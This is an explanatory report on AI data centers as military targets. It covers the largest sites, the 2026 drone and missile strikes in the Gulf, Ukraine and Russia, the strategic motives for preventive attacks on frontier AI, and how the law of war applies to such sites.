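# Data Centers as Military Targets and Agreements to Spare Them

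## What an AI data center is and why a state might attack one

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses computer servers and their power, cooling and network equipment. More than ten thousand operate worldwide, according to Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute. Banks use them to process payments, governments store records in them, and most phone apps depend on them. Over the past few years, technology companies have also built much larger ones for artificial intelligence. In 2026 armed forces began to attack commercial data centers, and analysts began to discuss strikes on the sites where companies train the most advanced AI. What an attacker would gain depends on what the servers are used for.

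### Chips, training and inference

AI models require enormous amounts of simple arithmetic. Accelerators are chips suited to this work because they do many calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google and Amazon design their own. The industry calls the processing power of these chips "compute" and often measures it in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to the research group's public database of AI sites, defines this unit as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak speed. One H100 performs about two quadrillion low-precision operations per second.

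AI companies use compute for training and inference. In training, they feed a model a vast body of text, images or other data and adjust its weights, which are internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until its output improves. In inference, they run the finished model to answer users or carry out tasks. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), a paper on AI as an instrument of national power, compares training to designing and prototyping a combat aircraft, and inference to flying the fleet every day. But unlike aircraft, model weights are a file, so if a company keeps a copy in another city, bombing the site where it trained the model leaves the model intact. The company would still lose the capacity to train its next model there and to run the current one for as many users.

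An outsider also cannot easily tell training sites from inference sites. Inference used to be less intensive than training, but Clancy and Naugle find that AI agents, which pursue long and complicated tasks with little supervision, now make it nearly as intensive. One site can also run many jobs at once for several customers.

An ordinary cloud data center stores files and runs websites and business software, mostly on general-purpose processors. A rack of its servers draws between five and fifteen kilowatts, while a rack of AI chips draws more than a hundred, according to Vogt and Kollars. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, expects the gap to widen. It projects in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that by 2027 one advanced rack, about the size of a large refrigerator, could have the peak demand of 65 households. That power turns into heat,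 which air cannot carry away fast enough at these densities, so the newest racks need liquid cooling. Many older data centers lack both the wiring and the plumbing for such racks, so a company that lost an AI site could not simply move replacement chips into the nearest cloud data center.

Whole sites differ even more in scale. A traditional data center uses 10 to 25 megawatts and a large AI center can exceed 100, according to IEA's *Artificial intelligence*. The biggest sites use far more than that.

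### The largest sites and their owners

Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, building permits and company statements. These five were the largest in its late November 2026 estimates. IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling.

| Site | Location | Owner of the chips | Known users | IT power (megawatts) | Compute (H100-equivalents) |
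|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | Microsoft, OpenAI | 636 | 769,000 |

The city of San Diego, for comparison, draws about 800 megawatts on average. The ranking changes quickly. Early in November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second at 946 megawatts, the same size Epoch gave it in August. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the record for power at a single site doubles every ten months and the record for compute every seven. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should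 reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. These are outsiders' estimates, and Epoch expects about four in five of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. That is accurate enough to show that Colossus 2 is far larger than a cloud data center, but not to be sure which of two sites next to each other in the table is bigger.

In Epoch's cost model, an AI data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and network equipment and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. At this rate Colossus 2 would cost roughly $47 billion, about two thirds of it for the equipment in its racks. The IEA puts capital spending by the largest technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025 and expects it to rise a further 75 percent in 2026.

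Often one company owns the chips and another uses them. Amazon owns the chips at New Carlisle, and Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on them. Oracle owns the chips that OpenAI uses in Abilene. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with its competitor Anthropic. Companies often keep such arrangements secret, so Epoch cannot always tell who is using a site or how much of it. A foreign planner with better sources would know more, but might still have to guess what a given hall was doing on a given day.

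Most of the very large sites are in the United States, especially in Texas, Ohio and Virginia. The 99 sites in Epoch's database have a total of 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, and the five in the table have more than a quarter of it. Vogt and Kollars report that developers plan to build two thirds of new American facilities in rural areas. Even so, of 21 large AI data centers under construction in the country, 19 are within 65 kilometers of a city of at least 100,000 people, according to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026).

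China's known sites are much smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a campus in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts and about 81,000 H100-equivalents, between 5 and 6 percent of the compute at Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's site at Zhangbei has about 130,000. These comparisons are uncertain because the database covers only about 46 percent of the world's AI compute (plausibly 30 to 79 percent), and Chinese sites are harder to document from permits. Companies are also building large sites outside the United States and China. Johor in Malaysia already has some, and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, is building one for OpenAI that Epoch projected would reach two million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028. That would be more than Colossus 2 has today, and the site is in the region where the first attacks on commercial data centers took place.

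AI data centers are large, fixed and costly. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) adds in *Clouds of war* (2026) that they are hard to hide and extremely expensive to protect from physical attack, and that their owners planned them as commercial property without considering military threats.

AI data centers are also slow to rebuild. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* reports that Amazon began clearing land at New Carlisle in February 2024 and had the first seven buildings running by June 2025. SpaceXAI brought its first chips online at Memphis in only about eight months, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, but it started from an existing building. Both projects were remarkably fast for construction, but a year is a long time in a war, or in a field where the record for compute doubles every seven months. A company that had to rebuild would also have to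 wait for chips, and the IEA expects a shortage of the high-speed memory inside them to last at least through the end of 2027.

### Why armed forces rent commercial cloud

Armed forces once kept their software on their own servers. According to WTOP's *The cloud revolution* (2026), this made information hard to find and deliver to the people who needed it. The US federal Cloud First policy encouraged agencies to move to commercial providers, and the Pentagon began to merge its data centers and shed much of its equipment. In December 2022 the US Department of Defense announced the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a contract under which it buys cloud services directly from commercial companies.

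Militaries now stay with commercial cloud providers mainly because of scale. Drones, satellites and other sensors produce more data every year, and commanders want software that can combine it, pick out targets and suggest decisions. UNIDIR judges that only commercial cloud providers can currently manage this volume. The Pentagon is also preparing for links to distant servers to fail. DefenseScoop, a defense news site, reports that a draft of the next cloud contract includes portable and vehicle-mounted systems and small deployable data centers. Units with that equipment would lose less if a large data center went down.

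AI has brought military and commercial computing closer together. Converge Digest's *U.S. Military Signs Major AI and Cloud Providers* (2026) reported that the Pentagon signed agreements in May 2026 with eight companies to put advanced AI on its classified networks. Four of them, SpaceX, Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft, own the chips at four of the five sites in the table, directly or through subsidiaries. The agreements do not establish that any of those four sites does military work. A company can serve military and civilian customers from the same building or from separate ones, and the two arrangements look alike from outside.

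### Three reasons to attack

A state might strike a data center to weaken an enemy's forces now, to hurt the enemy's economy and public, or to stop the enemy from gaining advanced AI. These aims call for different targets and different measures of success.

An attacker who wants to weaken the enemy's forces needs to hit a site that runs something those forces currently depend on. That may well be an ordinary cloud data center with few AI chips, and since cloud companies move work freely across borders, it may be in a neutral country. UNIDIR warns that a belligerent could therefore feel compelled to strike well outside the war zone. The attack helps only until the work resumes elsewhere, which may not take long if the provider is well prepared. Whether a site is a lawful target also depends largely on its contribution to military action.

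An attack on a data center can hurt the economy and the public even if the military doesn't use it. Vogt and Kollars point out that a strike on one data center also harms every organization that relies on it, so it can disrupt banks, payment services and shops at the same time. They interpret Iran's attacks in the Gulf in March 2026 largely as punishment for American companies and their regional customers, and as a threat of more attacks. An attacker with this aim wants people to notice the outage, so even a short one may be enough, and the best target is the site with the most customers or the best-known operator. One strike can serve both military and economic aims, and the Gulf attacks are hard to classify with confidence because no public information shows whether those data centers were supporting military operations.

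A state might want to stop a rival from gaining advanced AI because of what it expects that AI to make possible. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match capable humans at most mental work, and superintelligence would far surpass them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how AGI might lead to superintelligence. AI systems would help design better AI systems, which would help design still better ones, turning a modest lead into an overwhelming one before anyone else could catch up. Some analysts worry that the leader could then find and destroy an opponent's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defense, so that the opponent's nuclear weapons would no longer protect it.

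A government that believed this would have a motive to attack while it still could. This would be a preventive strike, meant to keep a rival from gaining a capability later rather than to respond to an attack already on its way, and it could come in peacetime. The natural target is a frontier AI data center, a site with enough specialized chips to train or run the most advanced models, and success would be measured by how many months the strike delayed the rival. Rendall and colleagues argue that a country racing to build superintelligence might also lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, and a neighbor could attack for that reason too.

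Researchers disagree about how seriously to take the forecast. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and others expect espionage to erode any lead. Rendall and colleagues answer that even an unjustified fear of a first strike can make states quick to strike. That reply is stronger for a crisis, when leaders have hours, than for a planned attack on another nuclear power's territory, which a government would have months to reconsider. Clancy and Naugle also raise the possibility of sabotage. In their model, two competing nations can each build up their own chips, electricity and skilled staff or degrade the other's. The model is a diagram of supposed causes without numbers, so it shows that sabotage is an option but not how likely a nation is to choose it.

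The country under attack can see the damage but has to infer the motive. If an enemy in a conventional war destroyed a large American data center because it served the Pentagon, the US government would have to decide whether the strike was an ordinary wartime attack or the start of a campaign to cripple the American AI industry, and the two might call for very different responses.

### Deterrence and the two kinds of stability

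Strategists describe such situations with terms from the nuclear age, such as deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by making the other side expect to lose more than it would gain, usually by threatening retaliation. In the dominant Cold War version, as Payne (2021) summarizes it, the United States and the Soviet Union were each so vulnerable to nuclear retaliation that neither could have enough reason to use nuclear weapons first.

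Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first when tension rises. American and Soviet experts called it "first strike stability", according to a University of Maryland paper. Arms race stability means that states have no incentive to build up their nuclear forces, according to a definition reported in a Carnegie Endowment (2013) study. The AI counterpart of arms race stability is race stability, in which neither side feels forced to build faster because the other does.

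A policy can improve race stability but damage crisis stability. Suppose a state threatens to destroy any site where a rival comes close to superintelligence. The rival may slow its AI development, but once a crisis begins, it may also decide to destroy the missiles aimed at its data centers before they are launched.

Cold War governments could count each other's missiles. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is hard to count, and tests of what a model can do are imprecise and often wrong. Anyone with satellite images can estimate a data center's power in megawatts, but the images don't show how good the software inside is. A rival is therefore likely to judge an AI program by its data centers, and to target them. Two governments looking at the same buildings could still disagree about who is ahead, and both could enter a war expecting to win.

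## Attacks on data centers in 2026

Armed forces had attacked data centers before 2026, but seldom with explosives and almost never at commercial sites. Microsoft reported that Russian cruise missiles hit Ukrainian government data centers at the start of the 2022 invasion. In 2024 Ukrainian hackers wiped data from a center linked to the Russian military. Attacks on data centers became common in 2026. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), by the British charity Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), cites a conservative NBC News estimate of 27 attacks by October 17, and more followed.

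The table lists the best-documented cases and one, in Dubai, for which the attacker's word is the only evidence.

| Date | Site and owner | Attacker and weapon | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Two Amazon sites, United Arab Emirates | Iran, Shahed drones | Amazon confirmed the damage |
| March 1 | Amazon site, Bahrain | Iran, drone | Amazon confirmed the damage; Iran's intent is unclear |
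| March 11 | Bank Sepah site, Tehran | Apparently the US or Israel, missile | Press report |
| April 1 | Amazon site, Bahrain | Iran, drone | Press report |
| April 2 | Oracle site, Dubai | Iran, weapon not stated | Iranian state media only |
| Late September | At least six sites in Ukraine, several owners | Russia | Press reports; Russia said such sites served Ukraine's forces |
| October 8 | Yandex site, Sasovo | Ukraine, drones | Yandex confirmed the shutdown |
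| October 9 | Yandex site, Kaluga | Ukraine, drones | Yandex confirmed the damage |
| October 10–12 | Yandex site, Vladimir | Ukraine, drones | Yandex confirmed the shutdown |
| October 14 | Sberbank site, Balakovo | Ukraine, drones | Sberbank confirmed the attack |
| October 18 | VK site near St. Petersburg | Ukraine, drones | VK confirmed the attack but denied any outage |
| By October 19 | Datagroup site, Kyiv | Russia, ballistic missile | Datagroup said it could not repair the site |

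### Iran's strikes in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28. Before dawn the next day, Iranian Shahed drones, which are cheap and explode on impact, hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. A third site, in Bahrain, was also damaged. A doctoral researcher at Georgia Tech wrote in an article that this was the first time a country deliberately attacked commercial data centers in wartime, but left open whether Iran was aiming at the one in Bahrain.

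Amazon said the strikes had damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that water from fire suppression had caused further damage. SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut, says the businesses that lost service included the taxi and delivery app Careem, the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay, and the software provider Snowflake. The UAE's banks also had widespread problems.

Cloud companies divide each region into "availability zones", clusters of one or more data centers far enough apart that a fire or power cut in one should not affect the others. Customers who run in several zones can expect to survive the loss of one, but drones can hit several zones in one night. Amazon acknowledged in September that the damage had spread across multiple zones and exceeded what its services were designed to withstand, according to *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting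 Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026).

The sites have recovered slowly. In March, Amazon warned that repairs would take a long time and advised customers to move their work out of the region. More than six months later, one damaged site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, and Amazon had set no date for completing repairs, according to MSN's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). On September 15, the company told customers that it could not restore data held only at two of the damaged sites. Most customers had already resumed work in other regions by using backups or copying data that was still accessible, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

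Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps said it had attacked data centers that supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. That support is possible but unproven. The American military uses AI models through a secure Amazon cloud, including in its campaign against Iran. But researchers at the law and policy journal Just Security, quoted in the Georgia Tech article, point out that the United States requires cloud companies to keep government and military data on American soil or on American bases. Moving it to the Gulf would take special authorization, and they knew of none. Amazon may therefore have been supporting the American military from data centers other than the ones Iran attacked.

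The Georgia Tech researcher suggests other motives, such as punishing the UAE for its ties to Washington or unsettling the world economy. Iran may also have hit data centers simply because it could. It launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain. Defenders shot down the vast majority, and those that got through also hit airports and hotels. Data centers have no air defenses of their own. With only four hits on data centers, it is hard to tell whether Iran was deliberately targeting them or hit them by chance.

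Iran's threats are better evidence that it meant to hit the data centers. Ten days after the first strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of about 30 sites linked to Google, Microsoft, Palantir, IBM, Nvidia and Oracle, and called them "enemy technology infrastructure". On March 31, state media announced that Iran would target American technology companies, including Apple, Meta, Intel, Cisco and Dell. The next day, according to the Financial Times, a drone hit an Amazon data center in Bahrain. Tangermann reports a major service disruption there in April.

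On April 2, Iranian state media said that Iranian forces had attacked an Oracle data center in Dubai. Neither Oracle nor the Dubai authorities appear to have confirmed this, and independent accounts do not support it. The Georgia Tech article, updated after the claim, counts four drones or missiles that hit data centers, which matches the three sites hit on March 1 and the Bahrain strike on April 1 and leaves none for Dubai. SMEX reports damage to Amazon's sites and to a UAE site of the British operator Pure DC, but none to Oracle's. Iran had just named Oracle as a target, so it had a reason to claim a hit whether or not one had occurred.

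### Strikes on data centers in Tehran

Far less is known about attacks on Iranian data centers. The Jerusalem Post reported that on March 11 a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a Tehran data center run by the state-owned Bank Sepah. SMEX cites civil society reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two data centers in the city, one reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guard. It is unclear whether the Bank Sepah site is one of them.

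Neither account describes the damage or the services lost, or gives an American or Israeli reason for the strikes. These strikes are less well documented than those in the Gulf, partly because Amazon had to tell thousands of customers what had happened to their data, while an Iranian state bank did not have to tell anyone. A count of attacks based on company statements will therefore miss more strikes in closed countries than in open ones.

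### What the Gulf strikes did to investment

Pure DC paused all its investments in the region after the damage to its site. Connor Martin reports in his Council on Foreign Relations article that insurance for data centers in the Gulf has become more expensive. He also expects customers to ask for assurances that the attacks will not happen again, which Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google cannot reasonably give. In mid-October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if fighting resumed.

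The largest project at risk is Stargate UAE, the campus that G42 is building for OpenAI. Emirati leaders presented it in May 2025, during a visit by President Trump. They planned for five gigawatts of power, about four times the current IT power of Colossus 2 in Memphis, and OpenAI was eventually to use a fifth of it. Iran has threatened the campus by name. In September 2026 Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that the UAE was revising the plan because of the attacks. Tangermann says Emirati officials announced the revision, while Martin says only that the project is "reportedly under review". According to MSN, OpenAI had still not signed a lease.

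If the reports are right, Iran has affected the construction of a frontier AI data center without hitting it. The campus's backers may be changing the plan that Epoch AI's projection for the site depends on. The reports do not show that the UAE has cancelled the campus, or that the drones alone delayed it.

### Russia's strikes on Ukraine

*Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Russia damaged at least six Ukrainian data centers in late September, including sites belonging to MiroHost, Parkovy and Datagroup. Russia also hit equipment of the telecom companies Kyivstar and Ukrtelecom. Ukrainian officials said a strike on September 23 cut fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. Another attack struck the city's Solomianskyi district on September 25. TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data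 centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) reports that at least three people died and seven were injured, including a child.

Russia said that Ukraine's armed forces were using the data centers and that military intelligence was using one of them. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, replied that "ordinary life is simply a target" (Morales, 2026, *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*). Outsiders can't easily check either statement. Some Ukrainian companies responded by moving their data abroad, which protects the data but doesn't help households whose connection runs through a damaged building.

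The strikes continued in October. Datagroup said on October 19 that a Russian ballistic missile had destroyed equipment at one of its Kyiv data centers and damaged the site beyond repair.

### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

Ukraine answered with a week of attacks on Yandex, Russia's largest search company, which also runs taxis, food delivery, payments and one of the country's main clouds. On the night of October 7, drones set fire to its data center at Sasovo, in the Ryazan region. Yandex shut the data center down and moved the work to other sites. In its public notice, the company mentioned a power outage but not drones. NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet traffic, measured connectivity on Yandex's network at about 70 percent of normal that day, according to Antoniuk's *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (2026).

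On October 9 drones hit the Yandex data center in Kaluga, a 63-megawatt site according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex's data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026) quotes the company's statement that several modules, or sections of the site, had stopped working entirely. Yandex shares fell about 4 percent. Over the following weekend drones hit a third Yandex site, in Vladimir, which shut down completely.

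The three sites had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, less than a tenth of the power at Colossus 2, but the attacks disrupted many services. Russians had trouble with email, taxis, food orders and payments, and in some homes the Alice voice assistant and its connected devices stopped working. More than a dozen outside services that ran on Yandex's servers also had problems, including retailers, internet providers and the Russian version of TikTok. Yandex Cloud had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026, but the company has not said how many the attacks affected.

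As in the Gulf, the provider's own backup arrangements were not enough. After the third strike, Yandex advised customers not to rely only on switching between parts of its cloud, and it arranged for competitors, including VK Cloud, to host some customers. It also changed its terms of service to exclude liability for failures caused by drone strikes.

Yandex restored service much faster than it can rebuild its data centers. The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reported on November 11 that most services were working again. But the sites hit in October had held roughly 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity, and the business newspaper Kommersant reported that full repairs could take up to six months. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) cites experts who thought restoration might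 take months or years. That estimate dates from October 23, before Yandex announced how much it had recovered.

Yandex reported on November 10 that engineers had regained access to 97.16 percent of the customer data in Yandex Cloud. The other 2.84 percent was lost because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had kept no backups on the platform. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes. Yandex said that customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. The percentages and the claim about backups come from the company, which has an interest in making the damage look small and its backup tools look good. But Amazon also reported from the Gulf that copies in other places survived and single copies often did not.

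Yandex's three supercomputers, which it uses to train AI models, were all in the data centers that Ukraine hit, two reportedly at Sasovo and one at Vladimir. The company never said whether the drones damaged them. In late October it moved all three to a new location, and it withdrew its revenue forecast for the year. The move suggests that at least part of the hardware survived. It also shows that a company can relocate some of its computing after an attack if the machines are small enough and it has somewhere to put them. The supercomputers run on Nvidia A100 chips, a 2020 model that sanctions would make hard to replace.

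### The attacks on Sberbank and VK

On October 14, Ukrainian drones hit a Sberbank data center in Balakovo, on the Volga. Sberbank is Russia's largest bank and Yandex's main domestic rival in AI. Reuters, in a report published by KSL as *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, called the site the biggest data center in Russia. Tom's Hardware described Yandex's Kaluga site the same way. The two outlets may be counting differently, since the Balakovo site was still under construction. The state news agency RIA Novosti reported in 2024 that the site would host the country's largest supercomputer, due to start operating in 2027.

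Sberbank confirmed the attack and said that all its services were running normally. This was probably because the data center was unfinished and had few services to disrupt, though some Russian commentators took it as proof that the bank protected its sites better than Yandex did. The site draws its electricity from the nearby Balakovo nuclear power plant, and there were no reports of damage to the plant.

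Four days later Ukraine attacked a data center near St. Petersburg that belongs to VK, which runs Russia's largest social network and was among the companies that had agreed to help Yandex's customers. The two sides' accounts differ more about this attack than about the others. Antoniuk's *Russian social media giant VK faces disruptions after data center drone strike* (2026) reports that VK confirmed the attack but denied that it had affected any service. Fire Point, the Ukrainian company that made the drones, claimed significant damage, and Ukrainian analysts reported that part of the roof had collapsed. Nobody has independently verified either side's claims. NetBlocks recorded a drop in VK's connectivity to 56 percent of normal, and the outage-tracking site Downdetector received about 6,600 complaints that day. VK's denial is therefore hard to believe in full, though the outage doesn't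 establish how much of the building Ukraine destroyed.

The Russian government has begun to treat data centers as sites that need military protection. The digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said his ministry was discussing defenses with the Defense Ministry. A decree that President Putin signed in August, before the attacks, allowed the state to take over the administration of poorly protected facilities.

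### Why Ukraine chose these targets

Zelensky said the strikes were retaliation: "they have attacked and continue to attack our data centers. We responded." This explains the timing, since the first Yandex strike came about two weeks after the worst Russian ones. Reuters saw a further aim of slowing Russia's AI efforts. The choice of sites partly supports this, since Ukraine hit every data center that held a Yandex supercomputer and the one where Sberbank planned to put the country's largest. But the VK site mainly stored photos, videos and other user data, according to Fire Point, and the Yandex sites were also among the most disruptive targets Ukraine could have picked if it only wanted Russians to notice. The choice of targets is consistent with both aims, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

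Zelensky also suggested that the strikes reduced the activity of Russian bots, the automated accounts that spread propaganda on social media, but nobody has established this. On October 13, Collins (2026) reported the drop as fact in the headline *Russian bot traffic decimated overnight after Ukraine drone strikes*. Martin noted three days later that others had disputed the claim. Supporting it would require counts of the same accounts before and after the strikes, and some sign that their operators depended on Yandex. A general outage is not enough, because it could just as well have kept ordinary Russians off social media. Until such data appear, the drop shouldn't count as an effect of the strikes.

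### Will frontier sites be next?

Phillips O'Brien, a historian of strategy, thinks the Yandex strikes have settled whether data centers are worth attacking. In *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* (2026), he calls the strikes "almost certainly" a sign of how war is changing and of what armed forces will now consider an effective and legitimate target. He also expects attacks on data centers in conflicts short of war. He bases his argument on how quickly a few drones disrupted daily life across Russia.

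That evidence is good as it applies to cloud data centers and the public who depend on them. O'Brien also cites a Russian campaign to play down the strikes as a sign that Moscow was worried, but this is weaker evidence, since a government would also play down damage that was small. O'Brien was writing on October 13, when the outages were at their worst. A month later most services were back, so the attacks look more like a severe temporary disruption plus a slow and expensive repair. That may still be a very good result for a few dozen drones.

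Martin judges that the strikes will have minimal effect on the global AI race, because Russia is nowhere near the front of it. A Kremlin-aligned university estimated that Russia is three to five years behind the United States and China, while Sberbank put the gap at no more than nine months. Sberbank's figure is probably too generous, because it is describing its own products. Either way, no site hit in 2026 trained a leading model. Amazon's Gulf sites were ordinary cloud data centers as far as anyone has shown, and Yandex's supercomputers used chips that were several years out of date.

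Location matters at least as much. Four of the best-documented attacks took place in the UAE and Bahrain, small states near Iran that have no nuclear weapons. Most frontier AI data centers are deep inside the United States, and most of the other known ones are in China. A state that attacked one of these with a missile or a swarm of drones would be striking the homeland of a nuclear power, which could retaliate with far more than a strike on a data center.

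The Russian case complicates this argument. Russia has nuclear weapons too, but it did not use them when Ukraine hit targets well inside its territory five times in eleven days. Ukraine, however, had been fighting off an invasion for more than four years, and Russia was already bombing its cities, so Ukraine had little left to fear from conventional escalation. China and the United States are at peace, and each would have a great deal to lose from a war. The Russian case suggests that nuclear weapons will not protect data centers once a major war is under way. It is much weaker evidence about whether a government would start a war to destroy one, which is the kind of attack considered by analysts who want to hold frontier sites at risk.

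Attackers could also use methods they can deny, such as arson and sabotage. On October 18, somebody tried to set fire to a data center in Vilnius, Lithuania, and Russia was accused of commissioning the attack. CEOBS thinks the target was probably equipment for Starlink, the satellite internet service, so the incident is weak evidence that anyone plans to attack data centers. But arson and sabotage don't require an air force or a declared war, so they could threaten a rural campus in Texas that Iran's drones can't reach. The biggest AI sites are also far larger than the ones Iran and Ukraine have hit, so an attacker would gain more from each success.

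The forecast therefore depends on where a frontier site is. A peacetime attack on a campus in the United States or China still looks unlikely, and nothing similar happened in 2026. If the two countries went to war, the events of 2026 give little reason to expect either to spare the other's data centers. Outside both countries, the danger is more immediate. A UN adviser quoted in Euronews' *Data centres are the new front line* (2026) argues that the strikes should make Europe reconsider where it builds its AI sites. Stargate UAE is the most exposed, because Iran has drones that can reach it, has already hit other data centers in the UAE, and has said it may attack this one.

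## What the law of war says about attacking a data center

Iran and Russia both justified their strikes by claiming that the data centers served enemy forces. If true, this matters legally, because an army may attack a privately owned building that helps the enemy fight. The main rules of the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, are in Additional Protocol I (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine have joined it. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, but they must still follow customary law, which contains the same basic rules.

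These rules apply to both sides, whoever started the war. Whether Iran had any right to attack the UAE is a separate question under the UN Charter. A lawyer advising a commander would ask whether the site is a military objective, how good the information is, how much harm civilians would suffer, and whether some other attack would harm them less.

### Is the site a military objective?

Under Article 52(2) of the protocol, an object is a lawful target only if it meets two conditions. By its nature, location, purpose or use, it must make "an effective contribution to military action". Destroying, capturing or disabling it must also offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Anything that fails either condition is a civilian object, and nobody may attack it. There is no category in between, so describing a site as "dual-use" has no legal effect of its own.

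A commercial data center is never a military objective by nature, as a fighter jet is. Its location seldom makes it one either, unless the servers are inside a military base. Most cases therefore depend on its current use or its purpose, meaning the enemy's intended future use. In Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the legal scholars Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt give storing and processing military intelligence, supporting operational planning and powering military AI as clear examples of an effective contribution to military action. A data center that only kept personnel records for the park rangers of the US Army Corps of Engineers would not make an effective contribution.

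The threshold for an effective contribution to military action is low, and it doesn't depend on how much of a site's work is civilian. In Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, Schmitt gives the example of a power plant that supplies a command post. The plant contributes effectively even if nearly all its electricity goes to homes.

A commander has to judge each object separately. If one building on a campus hosts military servers and the other six do not, only that one can become a target. The owner's other sites don't become targets either. Klonowska and Schmitt add that a contract between Amazon and the Pentagon is not enough to make an Amazon data center a target, because that particular data center must serve the military.

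The advantage must be military, so hurting the enemy's economy, frightening its public, or pressing its government to negotiate is not enough. The United States also treats objects that sustain a war economically as lawful targets, such as oil that a government exports to pay for its army. Most states and scholars reject this view because it would make almost any productive business a target. An enemy could use the American argument against the American AI industry, whose revenue and investment also support the government's budget.

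Lawyers also disagree about whether destroying one copy of a military's data offers a definite advantage when the same data is kept in five places. Klonowska and Schmitt think it does, but that the advantage is smaller and therefore justifies less civilian harm. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at West Point, argue in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) that backups may remove the advantage. UNIDIR holds that a commander must assess the advantage without regard to backups. Klonowska and Schmitt's answer is the most workable because the site can still be targeted, but a commander can't claim the full value of something the enemy can quickly replace.

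### What if the commander is unsure?

An attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target before striking it. If doubt remains, the prevailing view, which the Pentagon's law of war manual shares, is that the attacker must treat the site as civilian. There is no fixed percentage of certainty that an attacker must reach. Klonowska and Schmitt say the certainty required depends on how valuable the target is, how likely the attack is to work and how many civilians a mistake would hurt.

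There is little doubt that some data centers serve the military. The Intercept (2026) reports that Microsoft reserves two of its cloud regions, served by data centers in Des Moines and Northern Virginia, for the US Department of Defense. But Google says the Pentagon uses its general public cloud as well as separate networks, and the companies move work between sites. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that even providers often cannot see what a given data center supports.

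In *Bombing Clouds* (2026), Anne-Marie Buzatu of the ICT4Peace foundation rejects two simple rules for deciding whether a data center is a military target. One would ignore military work whenever civilians share the servers, even if that work made a real contribution to the enemy's operations. The other would treat every site with some military function as military, which would abolish the presumption that a doubtful site is civilian. Without such a rule, a commander needs intelligence about whose software the particular building runs.

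### Civilian harm and ways to reduce it

Attacking a military objective may still be unlawful in some circumstances. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, civilian injuries and damage to civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The comparison is based on what the commander could reasonably foresee, so a strike that causes more civilian harm than expected is not automatically unlawful.

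Foreseeable harm includes some effects far from the building. If a hospital loses its patient records and people die, those deaths count, but mere inconvenience does not. Klonowska and Schmitt write that trouble with online banking in Dubai would count only if it led to physical consequences, such as severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether a system that merely stops working counts as harm. As a result, the effects that people in the UAE and Russia noticed most, such as failed payments and missing taxis, may count for very little in the legal assessment.

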